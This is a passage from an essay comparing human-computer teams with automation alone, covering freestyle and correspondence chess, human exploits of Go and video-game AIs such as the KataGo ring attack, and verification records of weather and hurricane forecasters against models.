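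Engine chess also involves some human work, because people prepare the *opening book*, the stored list of moves that an engine plays automatically at the start. A comparison between centaurs and engines therefore mainly measures what people add during the game.

### Regan's analysis of the moves

Kenneth Regan, a computer chess researcher, tested whether the teams were stronger by examining their moves rather than their results. Regan (2013), in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to compare 850 performances by entrants in the eight freestyle tournaments with 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. Each performance covered at least 100 moves. About half of the engine performances came from computer championships and half from matches run by CEGT, an engine-testing group.

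Regan used three measures of quality:

- *Move-matching* is the percentage of moves that were also Stockfish's first choice.
- *Raw error* is the average amount, in Stockfish's evaluation, by which the moves fell short of its best move.
- *Scaled error* adjusts this for how lopsided the position is, because players make larger raw errors when one side is already ahead.

For the error measures, Regan left out positions in which one side was ahead by more than the value of three pawns.

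If teams and engines had been equally good, each should have held about half the top places. Freestyle entrants took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100 when ranked by move-matching, but slightly fewer than half the top places when ranked by either error measure.

The error measures are probably the better guide to strength, because a move can differ from Stockfish's first choice and be just as good. Teams may also match a later engine's moves more often because they compare several engines and play the move most of them agree on, or because they steer towards positions where the best move is obvious. Either practice would be a human contribution, but it would not necessarily win more games.

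The comparison is somewhat unfair to both sides. The engines' strong results on error came mainly from the CEGT matches, which allowed about three hours a side for a 60-move game, while freestyle players had between 75 minutes and two hours. But a freestyle team could run several computers at once, as the 2005 winners did, and Regan's figures can't separate the effect of the extra hardware from the human contribution.

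Regan dealt with one serious bias. An earlier version of the study had used Rybka 3 as the judge, and many of the teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka, so they were likely to agree with it. Regan replaced it with Stockfish, which existed only as an ancestor under another name when the tournaments took place. Stockfish rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, much less than the players had. Regan compares this to using a net to estimate the density of particles smaller than its holes. That can work for averages over many moves if the judge's mistakes don't favour one side.

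Tournament results point to a modest advantage for human-engine teams, or centaurs, over engines alone. According to Nickel, results from 2005 to 2008 favoured the centaurs, though engines drew many games. The centaurs did better in all-play-all tournaments than in those where pairings were announced at short notice, which suggests that much of their advantage came from preparing for particular opponents.

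### Later tournaments and the length of a game

By November 2013, some freestyle players thought that people no longer added anything to an engine in a 90-minute game, but still did when they had a day for each move. In games lasting a minute or less, people had been useless for some time. The economist Tyler Cowen, who had written about freestyle chess in a book on the future of work, described the players' discussion in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?*

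The Freestyle Battle, which began in February 2014, was a good test of centaurs against engines. Thirty invited players all played one another, with 90 minutes each plus 15 seconds a move, and in every round they could play as centaurs or let an engine play alone. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs led engines 53½–42½ in the games between them. The breakdown below comes from Nickel's figures.

| Engine playing alone | Games | Centaur wins | Draws | Centaur losses | Centaur score |
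|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (various versions) | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56% |
| Houdini 4 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69% |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| Cryptic (private engine) | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| All | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

The lead is suggestive but not conclusive, because two equally strong sides would split the 37 games with a winner at least this unevenly about one time in ten. The centaurs also had White, who moves first, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored about 65% with White and 44% with Black, so they would have scored about 54% if the colours had been shared evenly. Twenty of their 24 wins came with White. Nickel concluded that the centaurs' advantage came mainly from exploiting a good opening and almost vanished without one.

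The centaurs had no advantage against Cryptic, a private engine running on machines with 16 or 20 processor cores. Most freestyle players had far less computing power. Thirty games are too few to be conclusive, but by 2014 a human partner may have helped no more than a faster computer would.

People could still exploit an engine's predictability. According to *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*, Alcala noticed that an engine entry called Akhtar had lost with a particular defence in round 5, and used this to prepare for a later game against it. Alcala finished second. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) reported that Anson Williams of England won with a team of helpers. Teams also lost points through human error. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* lists games from the tournament in which someone entered the wrong move, and one in which a player short of time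 resigned after wrongly assuming a blunder.

Three years later, centaurs showed little advantage over engines. The Ultimate Challenge of 2017 offered $20,000 in prizes and drew about 80 entries. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a forum discussion by Ozymandias and Steamhammer (screen names), a participant calculated performance ratings after 20 rounds. Of the 60 entries with at least 18 games in one mode, 15 were centaurs. Five of these were in the top ten, but the three lowest-rated entries were also centaurs. Only 38 rating points separated first from tenth, which is worth about five points in every hundred games. An engine called Zor had the highest rating and went on to win the tournament.

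About 89% of the games were drawn. In the forum discussion *$20,000 ICUC*, Thomas A. Anderson, Cumnor and Ozymandias debated the results with other players. One of them, the developer of a widely used opening book, thought most of the wins came from mistakes in opening books or from games against a few weak entrants. Ozymandias still believed that a centaur played better than an engine, but by so little that it hardly mattered. Patrik Schoupal, one of the leading centaurs, wrote in a message the group discussed that engines had become so strong that a person could no longer suggest anything the engines hadn't already found. Ozymandias reported that more than 90% of games were drawn in an engine tournament that August with only 12 minutes a side.

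The time limit matters because people need time to help an engine. With 90 minutes plus 15 seconds a move, a player averages about a minute and three-quarters per move in a 60-move game. A centaur who spends one of those minutes comparing engines has little left for a deeper search. An engine playing alone loses no time to its operator. It plays its opening book instantly, which builds up spare time, and it keeps calculating while the opponent thinks. As engines improve, people also need longer to find something the engines have missed. This would explain why people stopped being useful in the fastest games first.

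These results suggest that the team phase in freestyle chess lasted about a decade. Commenters on avturchin (2018), *Gwern about centaurs*, disagree about whether teams in other kinds of work will last about as long.

### Seeing past the engines in correspondence chess

Correspondence chess players have days for each move, which they once sent by post and now send through a server. The International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them use engines. If people can still contribute anything in chess, they should be able to do so in this format.

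Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd world championship, gives some examples in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023). In a game against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, he reached a position that a well-known opening book had analysed up to move 21. The book recommended castling, and the engines of the time also favoured it because it left White a pawn ahead.

Edwards saw that the extra pawn was worthless. Castling would lead to an ending in which each side had a queen and a bishop, with White's bishop confined to light squares and Black's to dark ones. Black could then blockade the dark squares, where White's bishop could never attack, and White would make no progress. Edwards moved a rook instead, which led to an ending with rooks in place of queens that White could win. The engines could not search far enough ahead to prove the win. Black resigned 56 moves later.

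This is a good example of a justified override, because Edwards knew something nearly decisive about the position that the engines' evaluation left out, much like the broken leg in Meehl's example. In a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion, Edwards prepared a new 12th move that at first glance seemed to lose a piece. A shallow engine search made the same mistake, and only a deeper one showed that the move worked. However, Edwards chose these games because they went well, so they show that a person could see further than the engines but not how often this happened.

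Edwards believes the opportunity has nearly closed. Engines such as Leela and newer versions of Stockfish judge positions with neural networks, which learn from a very large number of examples instead of relying on rules written by programmers. Edwards thinks a person's main remaining hope is slow manoeuvring in positions where the pawns are locked and nothing changes for dozens of moves.

Edwards's game against Sergey Osipov, which began in 2020 in the world final, shows how slim that hope is. Edwards had a four-step plan to lure one of Black's pawns down the board and then attack on the other side. It took him until move 71 to get the pawn halfway. He thought the next step was possible but would take more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules make a draw. He tried something else, and the game was drawn after 119 moves.

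### The world finals

Before players had strong engines, correspondence chess games often had a winner. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses. Rhine, an American player, had two wins, two losses and eight draws in the 1997 US championship. In the 2023 championship, which allowed engines, Rhine drew all 12 games and tied for second, because only one game in the event had a winner.

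Edwards won the 32nd world final with two wins and 14 draws. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) pointed out that neither win had much to do with how well he played. One opponent apparently entered the wrong move by mistake, and the other seems to have forfeited nearly every game. The 120 games that didn't involve the second opponent produced one ordinary win, by Osipov against Thomas Schwetlick. Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win one of the drawn games.

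The 33rd final ended in August 2025, after almost three years. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) lists 126 draws and 10 wins. All 10 wins resulted from the sudden death of one player, the former world champion A. S. Dronov, during the tournament. The ten opponents who received those wins shared the title. The other six had drawn every game, including the one against Dronov, and finished half a point behind.

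### Measuring a contribution when every game is a draw

The results of the 33rd final can't show that the players contributed nothing, because no engine played alone in it. Even if one had, the comparison would probably have been uninformative.

Most strong players believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a serious mistake. If they are right, a team can score no more than half against opponents who never make one, however well it plays. Suppose an engine without human help would lose one game in 100 against these opponents and draw the rest, and that a good player working with it would prevent that loss. The engine alone would still have an 85% chance of drawing all 16 of its games in a final. It would usually finish level with the human-engine teams, so the results would not show the person's contribution.

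More games would help, but a final takes years. Another approach is to start games from positions in which a mistake is more likely to decide the result. The main tournament for engines, the Top Chess Engine Championship, already uses risky, unbalanced openings to avoid too many draws. If centaurs and unaided engines played both sides of such positions with the same hardware and several days a move, any remaining human contribution would be more likely to show in the score.

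The federation's more immediate problem is finding a champion. It could get only 15 qualified players to enter the 34th final, instead of the usual 17, and Tani proposed delaying the 35th until 2027 because that final might also be short of players. Edwards saw some promise in a tie-break rule proposed at the federation's 2023 congress.

In November 2025 a tournament began on the federation's server to test another idea, a scoring system devised by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist. Nickel (2025), who organised the tournament, reports in *Not all draws are the same* that draws now make up about 98% of games in many correspondence events. Under Rutar's system a win scores 5–0. A draw scores 3–1 in favour of the player who ends with more material (pieces and pawns), or 2–2 if neither does. Thirteen players entered, ten of them correspondence grandmasters, for a total of 78 games. One reader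 objected that extra material doesn't always mean better winning chances, and that players would stop making sacrifices.

Splitting draws in this way could reveal differences between players that don't show up in ordinary scoring, but it also changes the task. An engine designed for ordinary chess gains nothing by keeping an extra pawn in a drawn position. A person who tells the engine to keep it could score more points under the new system without finding a move that is better in ordinary chess.

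## Go and video games, where people beat programs by finding their weaknesses

The chess teams needed engines of their own to compete with engines, but in Go and some video games, people playing without computer help have beaten programs that were otherwise much stronger. They found situations the program handled badly and steered the game towards them. These contests come closest to a strict reversal, so it matters whether people regained the lead in the game as a whole or only against one program.

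In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround the most territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it.

### AlphaGo's matches

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1. Lee won the fourth game. His 78th move was one that AlphaGo's calculations had not covered, and the program then made a series of poor moves and resigned, according to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), an article in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. In 2017 a stronger version won 60 online games without a loss and then beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie 3–0. Lee later called such programs an "entity that cannot be defeated", according to CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023).

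AlphaGo led the match before and after Lee's win, so the win was not a reversal. But it showed that a single unusual position could make the program play badly.

### A weak program that beats KataGo

Wang and colleagues searched for such positions automatically by training an attacking program, or *adversary*, in repeated games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's likely replies.

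The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early. This ended the game while a few of the adversary's stray stones still stopped KataGo's territory from counting. The adversary won 99.9% of games. After a hand-written rule kept KataGo from passing too soon, the adversary lost all 1,000 of its games.

The researchers trained a second adversary against the repaired program, and it found a more serious weakness. KataGo misjudges large groups of its own stones that form a closed ring. The adversary gets KataGo to build such a ring, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. With 4,096 steps of search per move, far more than it needs to beat any human, KataGo lost 97% of games. Even with 10 million steps, which take over an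 hour per move on a good home computer, it lost 72%.

Tony Wang, who led the study and is a novice at the game, beat the adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another, according to the records in *Human games*. As in rock-paper-scissors, the novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats every novice.

### Why self-play could leave the weakness

KataGo learned by *self-play*, playing against itself and adjusting its network to favour the moves that led to wins. In theory, an idealised form of self-play produces a strategy that no opponent can exploit, because each weakness leads to lost games until training removes it.

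In practice, both sides in self-play have the same blind spots. If the program misjudges a ring of stones in danger as safe, neither copy attacks it, so the mistake rarely loses a game and training does little to correct it. An opponent that played differently might have found the weakness early.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested another explanation for the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that this might prevent it from evaluating large groups correctly. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a different design, a vision transformer, and adversaries beat it in the same way. The convolutional design therefore can't be the sole cause. Self-play remains a likely cause, though the weakness could come from something else these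 programs have in common. With ordinary training, the new program became more vulnerable as it got stronger.

### Pelrine's wins

Kellin Pelrine used the ring attack to win 14 of 15 games, as news outlets reported in February 2023. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* describes Pelrine as a strong amateur. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo program unconnected with the researchers. Pelrine even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several other leading programs.

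These wins are a strict reversal only against those particular programs, which were well ahead of human players until someone knew how to exploit their weaknesses. Pelrine didn't become stronger than the top professionals, who would still have lost to KataGo in an ordinary game.

### Three attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others. One was the vision transformer, and the other was nine rounds of alternately training an adversary to attack KataGo and training KataGo to resist it. They then trained new adversaries against each defence.

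| Defence | Original adversary's win rate | New adversary's win rate | Computing used to train the new adversary, as a share of the program's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | – | – |
| Training on ring positions | 0% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a few per cent | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% | 467% |

The new adversaries achieved their win rates against programs using 65,536 steps of search, more than the programs used in tests of the original adversary. The last cost is high mainly because the transformer had little training.

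The defences stopped the attack they were built for, but not a new version of it. To a person, the new rings look much like the old ones and are just as easy to handle, because a defender can capture the attacker's stones inside the ring first. The networks didn't generalise from the old rings to the new ones.

The repairs made attacks harder. A separately trained adversary beat the program from the nine-round defence in 81% of games at 512 steps of search, but in only 4% at 4,096. Pelrine also tried to copy the new attacks by hand. One took more than 20 attempts to work against a KataGo version with a year of ring training. Another, which used a bigger ring, worked on the third attempt, even though KataGo was searching 4,096 steps per move. A third, which didn't use a ring, worked only when KataGo hardly searched.

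Tseng and colleagues estimate that an amateur would choose the right defence in these positions almost every time. A person far weaker than KataGo could therefore save the game by taking over at the right moment. That moment would be hard to recognise, because KataGo would still be winning easily by its own estimate.

### Shin Jin-seo's match in 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match in Seoul. 천 (2026) reported in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* that Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, and that he had a two-stone head start. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reported in September that he was the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine had done so years earlier.

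The head start was worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. He lost the first game after its third move upset his preparation. He won the second by 4.5 points, choosing a long opening sequence that settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. In the third, he avoided fights, built secure territory and won by 11.5 points, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

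Both margins were smaller than the head start. KataGo made up about 12 points in the second game and about 5 in the third, though a player who is ahead may give up points to keep the win safe. The match therefore suggests that the best human can sometimes hold a two-stone lead against a program with little time per move, but it is not a strict reversal. The result is still impressive because KataGo had dominated earlier professionals who had the same head start.

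### OpenAI Five and four days of public games

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's bases. OpenAI started with a program for a simpler one-on-one version and, in 2017, invited players at a tournament to beat it any way they could. They played more than 1,000 games, according to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2*, and found several ways to win, such as luring the enemy's computer-controlled soldiers into an endless chase. A professional won by buying a healing item unusually early, a tactic that was new to the program.

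OpenAI Five, the full five-player system, lost matches in 2018 but beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 on 13 April 2019. OpenAI then opened it to the public from 18 to 21 April. OpenAI explained that it had known the one-on-one program was exploitable and wanted to find out whether OpenAI Five was too.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. It lost the other 42 to 29 teams. The win rate is a little flattering because the human side abandoned 3,140 of the games that the program won. Without those, the program won 99.0%.

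One team beat OpenAI's Dota 2 program 10 times, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). This was almost certainly not luck, because a team with average chances could have played without sleep for the whole event, at the usual 45 minutes a game, and expected less than one win. But the record isn't enough to tell whether the team had found a weakness or was just very good. GamesBeat reported that 63% of the 115 people who beat the program held the game's top rank. OpenAI said nobody had found "easy-to-execute exploits", according to *Our New DoTA-Playing Overlords*.

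Four days is a short test, however. People had used KataGo for about three years before the first known exploit of its weakness with rings. OpenAI Five's training ended on 22 April, the day after the public games, so players had no time to study their results and try again. They would also have met a stronger opponent if OpenAI had continued, since a version it retrained from scratch over the next two months beat the April version in more than 98% of games.

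OpenAI Five won at a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without certain items. It was better than the experts at that version, and its 42 losses don't mean that experts retook the lead.

### AlphaStar and the camera

DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game in which each player manages an economy and an army in real time. It won its first ten games against two professionals, beating Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz five times each. Komincz then beat it in a live exhibition game in January 2019.

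The versions of the program that won earlier could see the whole visible map at once, but the version that lost had to move a camera around as a person does and had trained for only a week. Komincz also knew more about his opponent by then, and one game isn't enough to tell how much each of these differences contributed to his win.

Later in 2019, a version that used the camera ranked above 99.8% of active players on the public ladder, the game's online ranking system, so the camera was not a lasting obstacle. But ladder opponents had little chance to study the program, because they usually met it only once and didn't know what it was. A rank above 99.8% also doesn't show that it was better than the best professionals, so Komincz's win doesn't meet the first condition for a strict reversal.

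### Adapting people, gaps in training and changed rules

A frozen program can't learn from a loss. A human champion who lost a large ring would probably watch for rings in the next game, but the program Pelrine played lost to the same trick 14 times. People can exploit this only if they find a weakness, though, and players found far fewer in OpenAI Five than in the one-on-one program.

These weaknesses come from gaps in training. Examples include KataGo's weakness against rings and the "Flying Dagger", a complicated opening sequence that early versions of KataGo misplayed until the developer added positions from it to the training games. Tseng and colleagues left those positions out when training their vision transformer, and a professional used the sequence to beat it. Shin also played the sequence against KataGo in 2026, but to leave less of the board open.

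Training against more varied opponents may leave programs with fewer weaknesses. OpenAI Five played a fifth of its training games against older versions of itself, with randomly varied heroes and items. AlphaStar trained in a league in which some programs specialised in beating others. Wang and colleagues suggest such leagues as a possible remedy for Go programs, but didn't test one.

Changes to the rules or the interface can let people win without adapting or finding a hidden weakness in the program. Shin's extra stones are the clearest example. OpenAI (2018) reported that a human team took a game from OpenAI Five in August 2018 after the audience deliberately chose bad heroes for the program. A human team might also have lost with those heroes. OpenAI Five lost again later that month, after a recent change to the rules for couriers, which carry items to the heroes. OpenAI's *The International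 2018 Results* attributed the loss to bugs and too little training, not to the rule change.

An edge that depends on a program's weakness can shrink quickly if the developer keeps training the program. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. In their nine-round defence, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. People who rely on a known trick will therefore tend to lose their edge unless someone keeps finding new tricks.

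In Go, people have relied heavily on machines to find programs' weaknesses. The one-on-one Dota players discovered their tricks themselves, but Pelrine learned the ring attack from a program that had played KataGo far more often than any person could. Once the idea was public, online players found other ring positions that worked. Even Shin, who beat KataGo with solid, ordinary Go, reportedly studies with AI for more than ten hours a day.

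## Verification records of weather, flood and hurricane forecasters

Unlike Go players, who compete against computers, weather forecasters start with a computer model's forecast, change it where they think it is wrong, and issue the result. Weather services archive both versions, so their records can show how much people improved on the models and how that changed as the models got better.

Hardly anyone now forecasts without a model, so the verification records leave out unaided experts and can't confirm a strict reversal, in which those experts regain an edge over automation.

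### How models and people make a forecast

A conventional weather model starts from an estimate of current conditions, based on observations. It divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves physical equations to calculate how the air in each cell will change over a short interval, then repeats this until it reaches the day being forecast. This method, called *numerical weather prediction*, requires a supercomputer. Small errors in the starting estimate grow with time, so weather services also run an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that typically start from slightly different conditions. The ensemble average tends to be more accurate than a single run, and the spread indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

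AI weather models also begin with the current conditions, but they don't solve the equations. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* explains that developers train most of them on "reanalysis" datasets, global records of past weather covering many decades. The models learn how variables such as pressure, wind and temperature are related, and use those relationships to estimate what comes next. They run much faster than conventional models.

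Raw forecasts contain regular errors. A coarse grid can't represent a narrow valley, for instance, and a model may be too warm in the same place every winter. *Statistical post-processing* corrects such errors using the model's own record. One long-established method, called model output statistics or MOS, fits equations that relate a model's past forecasts to what weather stations went on to measure. Another keeps a running estimate of the model's bias at each place. Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014), in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, give the version that American forecasters were using in 2012:

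new bias = 0.98 × old bias + 0.02 × latest error.

The software subtracts this bias from the next forecast. The small weight on the latest error stops one odd day from upsetting the correction, but also slows it. Suppose a model suddenly starts running 5 degrees too warm because it has missed fresh snow on the ground. A forecaster can see the snow on the first morning, but software that updates its estimate once a day will take about 34 days to remove half the error.

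Novak and colleagues also describe what forecasters changed at the Weather Prediction Center, a national office in Maryland. For rain, they drew lines of equal rainfall on a map by hand, and software turned them into a grid. They relied mainly on observations for the first 6 to 12 hours and almost entirely on blends of models beyond 36 hours. For temperatures three to seven days ahead, they chose how much weight to give each model and then edited the result at any of 448 places. They sometimes threw out a model run, for example because it contained a spurious tropical cyclone.

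Meteorologists have long worried about how relying on computer models affects forecasters. Stuart, Market and colleagues (2006), in *The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process*, credit Snellman with first describing this growing reliance, in 1977. Snellman called it "meteorological cancer", meaning that forecasters were giving up meteorology and simply passing on whatever the computer produced. At a 2004 meeting that Stuart and colleagues helped to run, forecasters said that producing graphics and text could take up more of their work than analysing the weather. Bosart argued in 2003 that forecasters might lose the ability to recognise when to depart from the model.

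Snellman feared deskilling, which can't be measured directly because the archives have no scores for unaided forecasters. A shrinking improvement over the models would be an indirect sign of it. At the Weather Prediction Center, however, the forecasters' improvement over the best single rainfall model nearly doubled in the five years to 2012. This is weak evidence against deskilling, because forecasters could have become better at using the model while becoming worse at forecasting without it.

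### Rain and temperature forecasts up to 2012

Novak and colleagues compared two decades of the center's rainfall forecasts with those of the models its staff had used. Their main measure was the *threat score* for areas that received at least an inch of rain in a day:

threat score = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms).

The threat score ignores places where little rain was correctly forecast, because counting them would make any forecast look good. Suppose 100 squares on the map get an inch of rain and a forecast marks 100 squares, 40 of them correctly. There are 40 hits, 60 misses and 60 false alarms, so the score is 40/160, or 0.25. The main American global model, the GFS, scored 0.25 for the first forecast day in 2012, up from 0.14 in 1993.

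The forecasters scored 20% to 40% higher than both the GFS and the NAM, an American regional model. At its long-term rate of improvement, the GFS would have needed about 13 years to match them. The lead was 14 years in a 2001 evaluation, so a decade of improvement in the model had not narrowed the gap much. The forecasters had improved too, because they were using the model. From year to year, their scores correlated closely with those of the GFS (0.88) and the NAM (0.91).

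But the forecasters issued their forecast five hours after the GFS run came out and seven hours after the NAM, so they could look at newer observations. From the mid-2000s they could also see the forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, whose model was better than either American one. Someone who merely copied its forecasts would have appeared to improve on the GFS. From 2008 to 2012, the forecasters improved on the European model by only 5% to 15%.

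Even that comparison was with a single, uncorrected model. The center also had an automated product that averaged many models, corrected their biases and added local detail from rainfall records. It smoothed the forecast more where the models disagreed, and it was available an hour before the forecasters' deadline. In 2012 its threat score was statistically indistinguishable from theirs, both one day and three days ahead.

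Some meteorologists had suggested that people would be most useful in dangerous weather. When Novak and colleagues raised the threshold to three inches of rain in a day, the forecasters' first-day forecasts for 2012 beat both the GFS and the European model, but not the automated blend. Three days ahead, the forecasters had no significant advantage over any of the better models.

The temperature results were similar. From 2007 to 2012 the forecasters' errors in predicting daily maximum temperatures were 7% to 9% smaller than those of MOS based on the midnight UTC run of the GFS. They were also 4% to 5% smaller than those of MOS based on the noon UTC run, which came out four hours after the human forecast, so newer data can't explain that gain. Small changes to the MOS figure typically reduced the error by about 5%, while changes of at least 8°F reduced it by about 15%. This suggests that forecasters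 could recognise at least some of the occasions when MOS was badly wrong. The staff who adjusted sales forecasts in the supply-chain research also did better with large changes than with small ones.

In 2012 the forecasters also beat every raw model. But after Novak and colleagues applied the bias correction, the mean of the European ensemble was significantly more accurate than the forecasters for days five to seven. The forecasters had access to bias-corrected models and could choose how to weight them, so they would have done better on average by passing on the corrected European mean unchanged.

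Novak and colleagues concluded that it was premature to claim that people were still superior, and asked whether that superiority had already ended. Their conclusion covered only the accuracy of two kinds of forecast over two years. Post-processing depends on repeated errors, so it struggles with rare situations, and a yearly average can hide a few valuable human overrides. This is the same argument as Meehl's broken leg, and it is reasonable, but Novak and colleagues had no separate scores for the most critical cases to test it with.

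The length of the team phase, when forecasters working with a machine outperformed the machine alone, therefore depends on which automated forecast is used for comparison. In 2012, forecasters still clearly improved on the GFS. Compared with the best automated forecast available at the time, they no longer improved predictions of maximum temperature five to seven days ahead, and they no longer showed any advantage for rain.

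### Hurricane tracks and the choice of baseline

The US National Hurricane Center has one of the most detailed public verification records. Every six hours it forecasts the position and wind strength of each storm in the Atlantic and eastern North Pacific, up to five days ahead. After the season it compares these forecasts with its own reconstruction of each storm. The error in a track forecast is the distance between the storm's predicted and actual positions.

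Some seasons have storms that are easier to predict, so the center also calculates skill. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, give the formula:

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

The center's usual baseline for track forecasts is CLIPER5, a simple statistical model that uses the storm's recent motion and the behaviour of past storms but no information about the current atmosphere. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official forecasts had an average track error of 20 nautical miles at 12 hours, 53 at two days and 162 at five days. (A nautical mile is 1.85 km.) CLIPER5's error at two days was 191 nautical miles, so the official skill was 72%. The official errors were below the average of the previous five years at every lead time. In the eastern Pacific, the official errors ranged from 19 nautical miles at 12 hours to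 100 at five days, and the forecasts set accuracy records at every lead time from one to five days.

The same formula works with any baseline. The center scored the official forecasts and many models on the same set of cases, and the figures below are calculated from the 135 two-day Atlantic forecasts in that set. The official error for these forecasts was 49.2 nautical miles.

| Baseline | Its error (nautical miles) | Skill of the official forecast |
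|---|---|---|
| CLIPER5 (recent motion and past storms) | 191.0 | +74% |
| GFS | 78.9 | +38% |
| European model | 65.2 | +25% |
| HCCA (a weighted blend of models) | 52.5 | +6% |
| Google DeepMind's model | 41.4 | −19% |

The forecasters' work is the same in every row, so the choice of baseline can make them look indispensable (the GFS) or like a hindrance (DeepMind). The fairest baseline for measuring the human contribution is the best automated forecast that people could have identified and issued at the time. CLIPER5 helps account for the difficulty of a season, but nobody would issue its forecast today.

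The baseline can also change partway through a record. Before 1998, the Weather Prediction Center scored its temperature forecasters against an older statistical method, and they beat it by more than they later beat MOS. Part of the apparent decline in their advantage over the full record comes from the switch to a better baseline.

### Forecasters and DeepMind's model in 2025

Hurricane forecasters were roughly level with the best automated blends until Google DeepMind's new model arrived in 2025. A storm's track depends on winds across a large part of the globe, while its strength depends on processes near its core, so conventional forecasting generally uses one kind of model for track and a finer, local kind for strength. DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes the new model, which predicts both. The company trained it on nearly 20 terabytes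 of global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 past storms. It uses grid squares 28 km across, which meteorologists had considered too coarse for predicting a storm's strength, and DeepMind says it doesn't yet fully understand why this resolution is enough. In 2025 the model produced 50 forecasts at a time.

The center scored the average of these forecasts. Each pair below gives the average error of the official forecast, then that of the model.

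| Lead time | Atlantic track (nautical miles) | Eastern Pacific track (nautical miles) | Atlantic wind speed (knots) | Eastern Pacific wind speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 20.4 / 19.6 | 18.0 / 18.3 | 6.1 / 7.1 | 5.4 / 6.3 |
| 1 day | 31.1 / 26.4 | 27.3 / 27.5 | 9.3 / 9.4 | 7.9 / 8.6 |
| 2 days | 49.2 / 41.4 | 41.1 / 38.7 | 13.1 / 12.3 | 10.3 / 11.5 |
| 3 days | 81.4 / 66.5 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 10.5 / 12.9 |
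| 4 days | 113.9 / 111.7 | 77.8 / 56.7 | 17.2 / 17.3 | 14.5 / 15.9 |
| 5 days | 168.5 / 173.1 | 111.9 / 87.3 | 20.4 / 21.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

Cangialosi and colleagues describe the model as slightly better than the official track forecast in the Atlantic up to three days ahead. This understates the difference, since the model's errors were 15% to 18% smaller at every lead time from one day to three. By five days the official forecast was a little better. In the eastern Pacific, the two were about equal for the first day and a half, but after that the model was more accurate, with errors 27% smaller at four days and 22% smaller at five.

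Forecasters did better on wind speed. In the eastern Pacific the official forecast beat the model at every lead time, by 19% at three days. In the Atlantic the two were close, with the model ahead at around two days and the forecasters ahead at 12 hours and five days.

The timing of the comparison is fair to the forecasters because the center scores only model output that they could have had in time. A 12:00 run of the GFS, for example, isn't ready until about 16:00, an hour after the official forecast goes out. If the latest run of a model is late, software takes the previous run and shifts it to match the storm's current position.

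The samples are small, however, with only 59 five-day forecasts in the Atlantic comparison and 49 in the eastern Pacific. The center had issued many of them six hours apart for the same storm, so their errors weren't independent. The comparison also leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, because the model wasn't yet available. Cangialosi and Martinez also co-authored DeepMind's paper, though an average distance on a shared set of cases leaves little room for favouritism.

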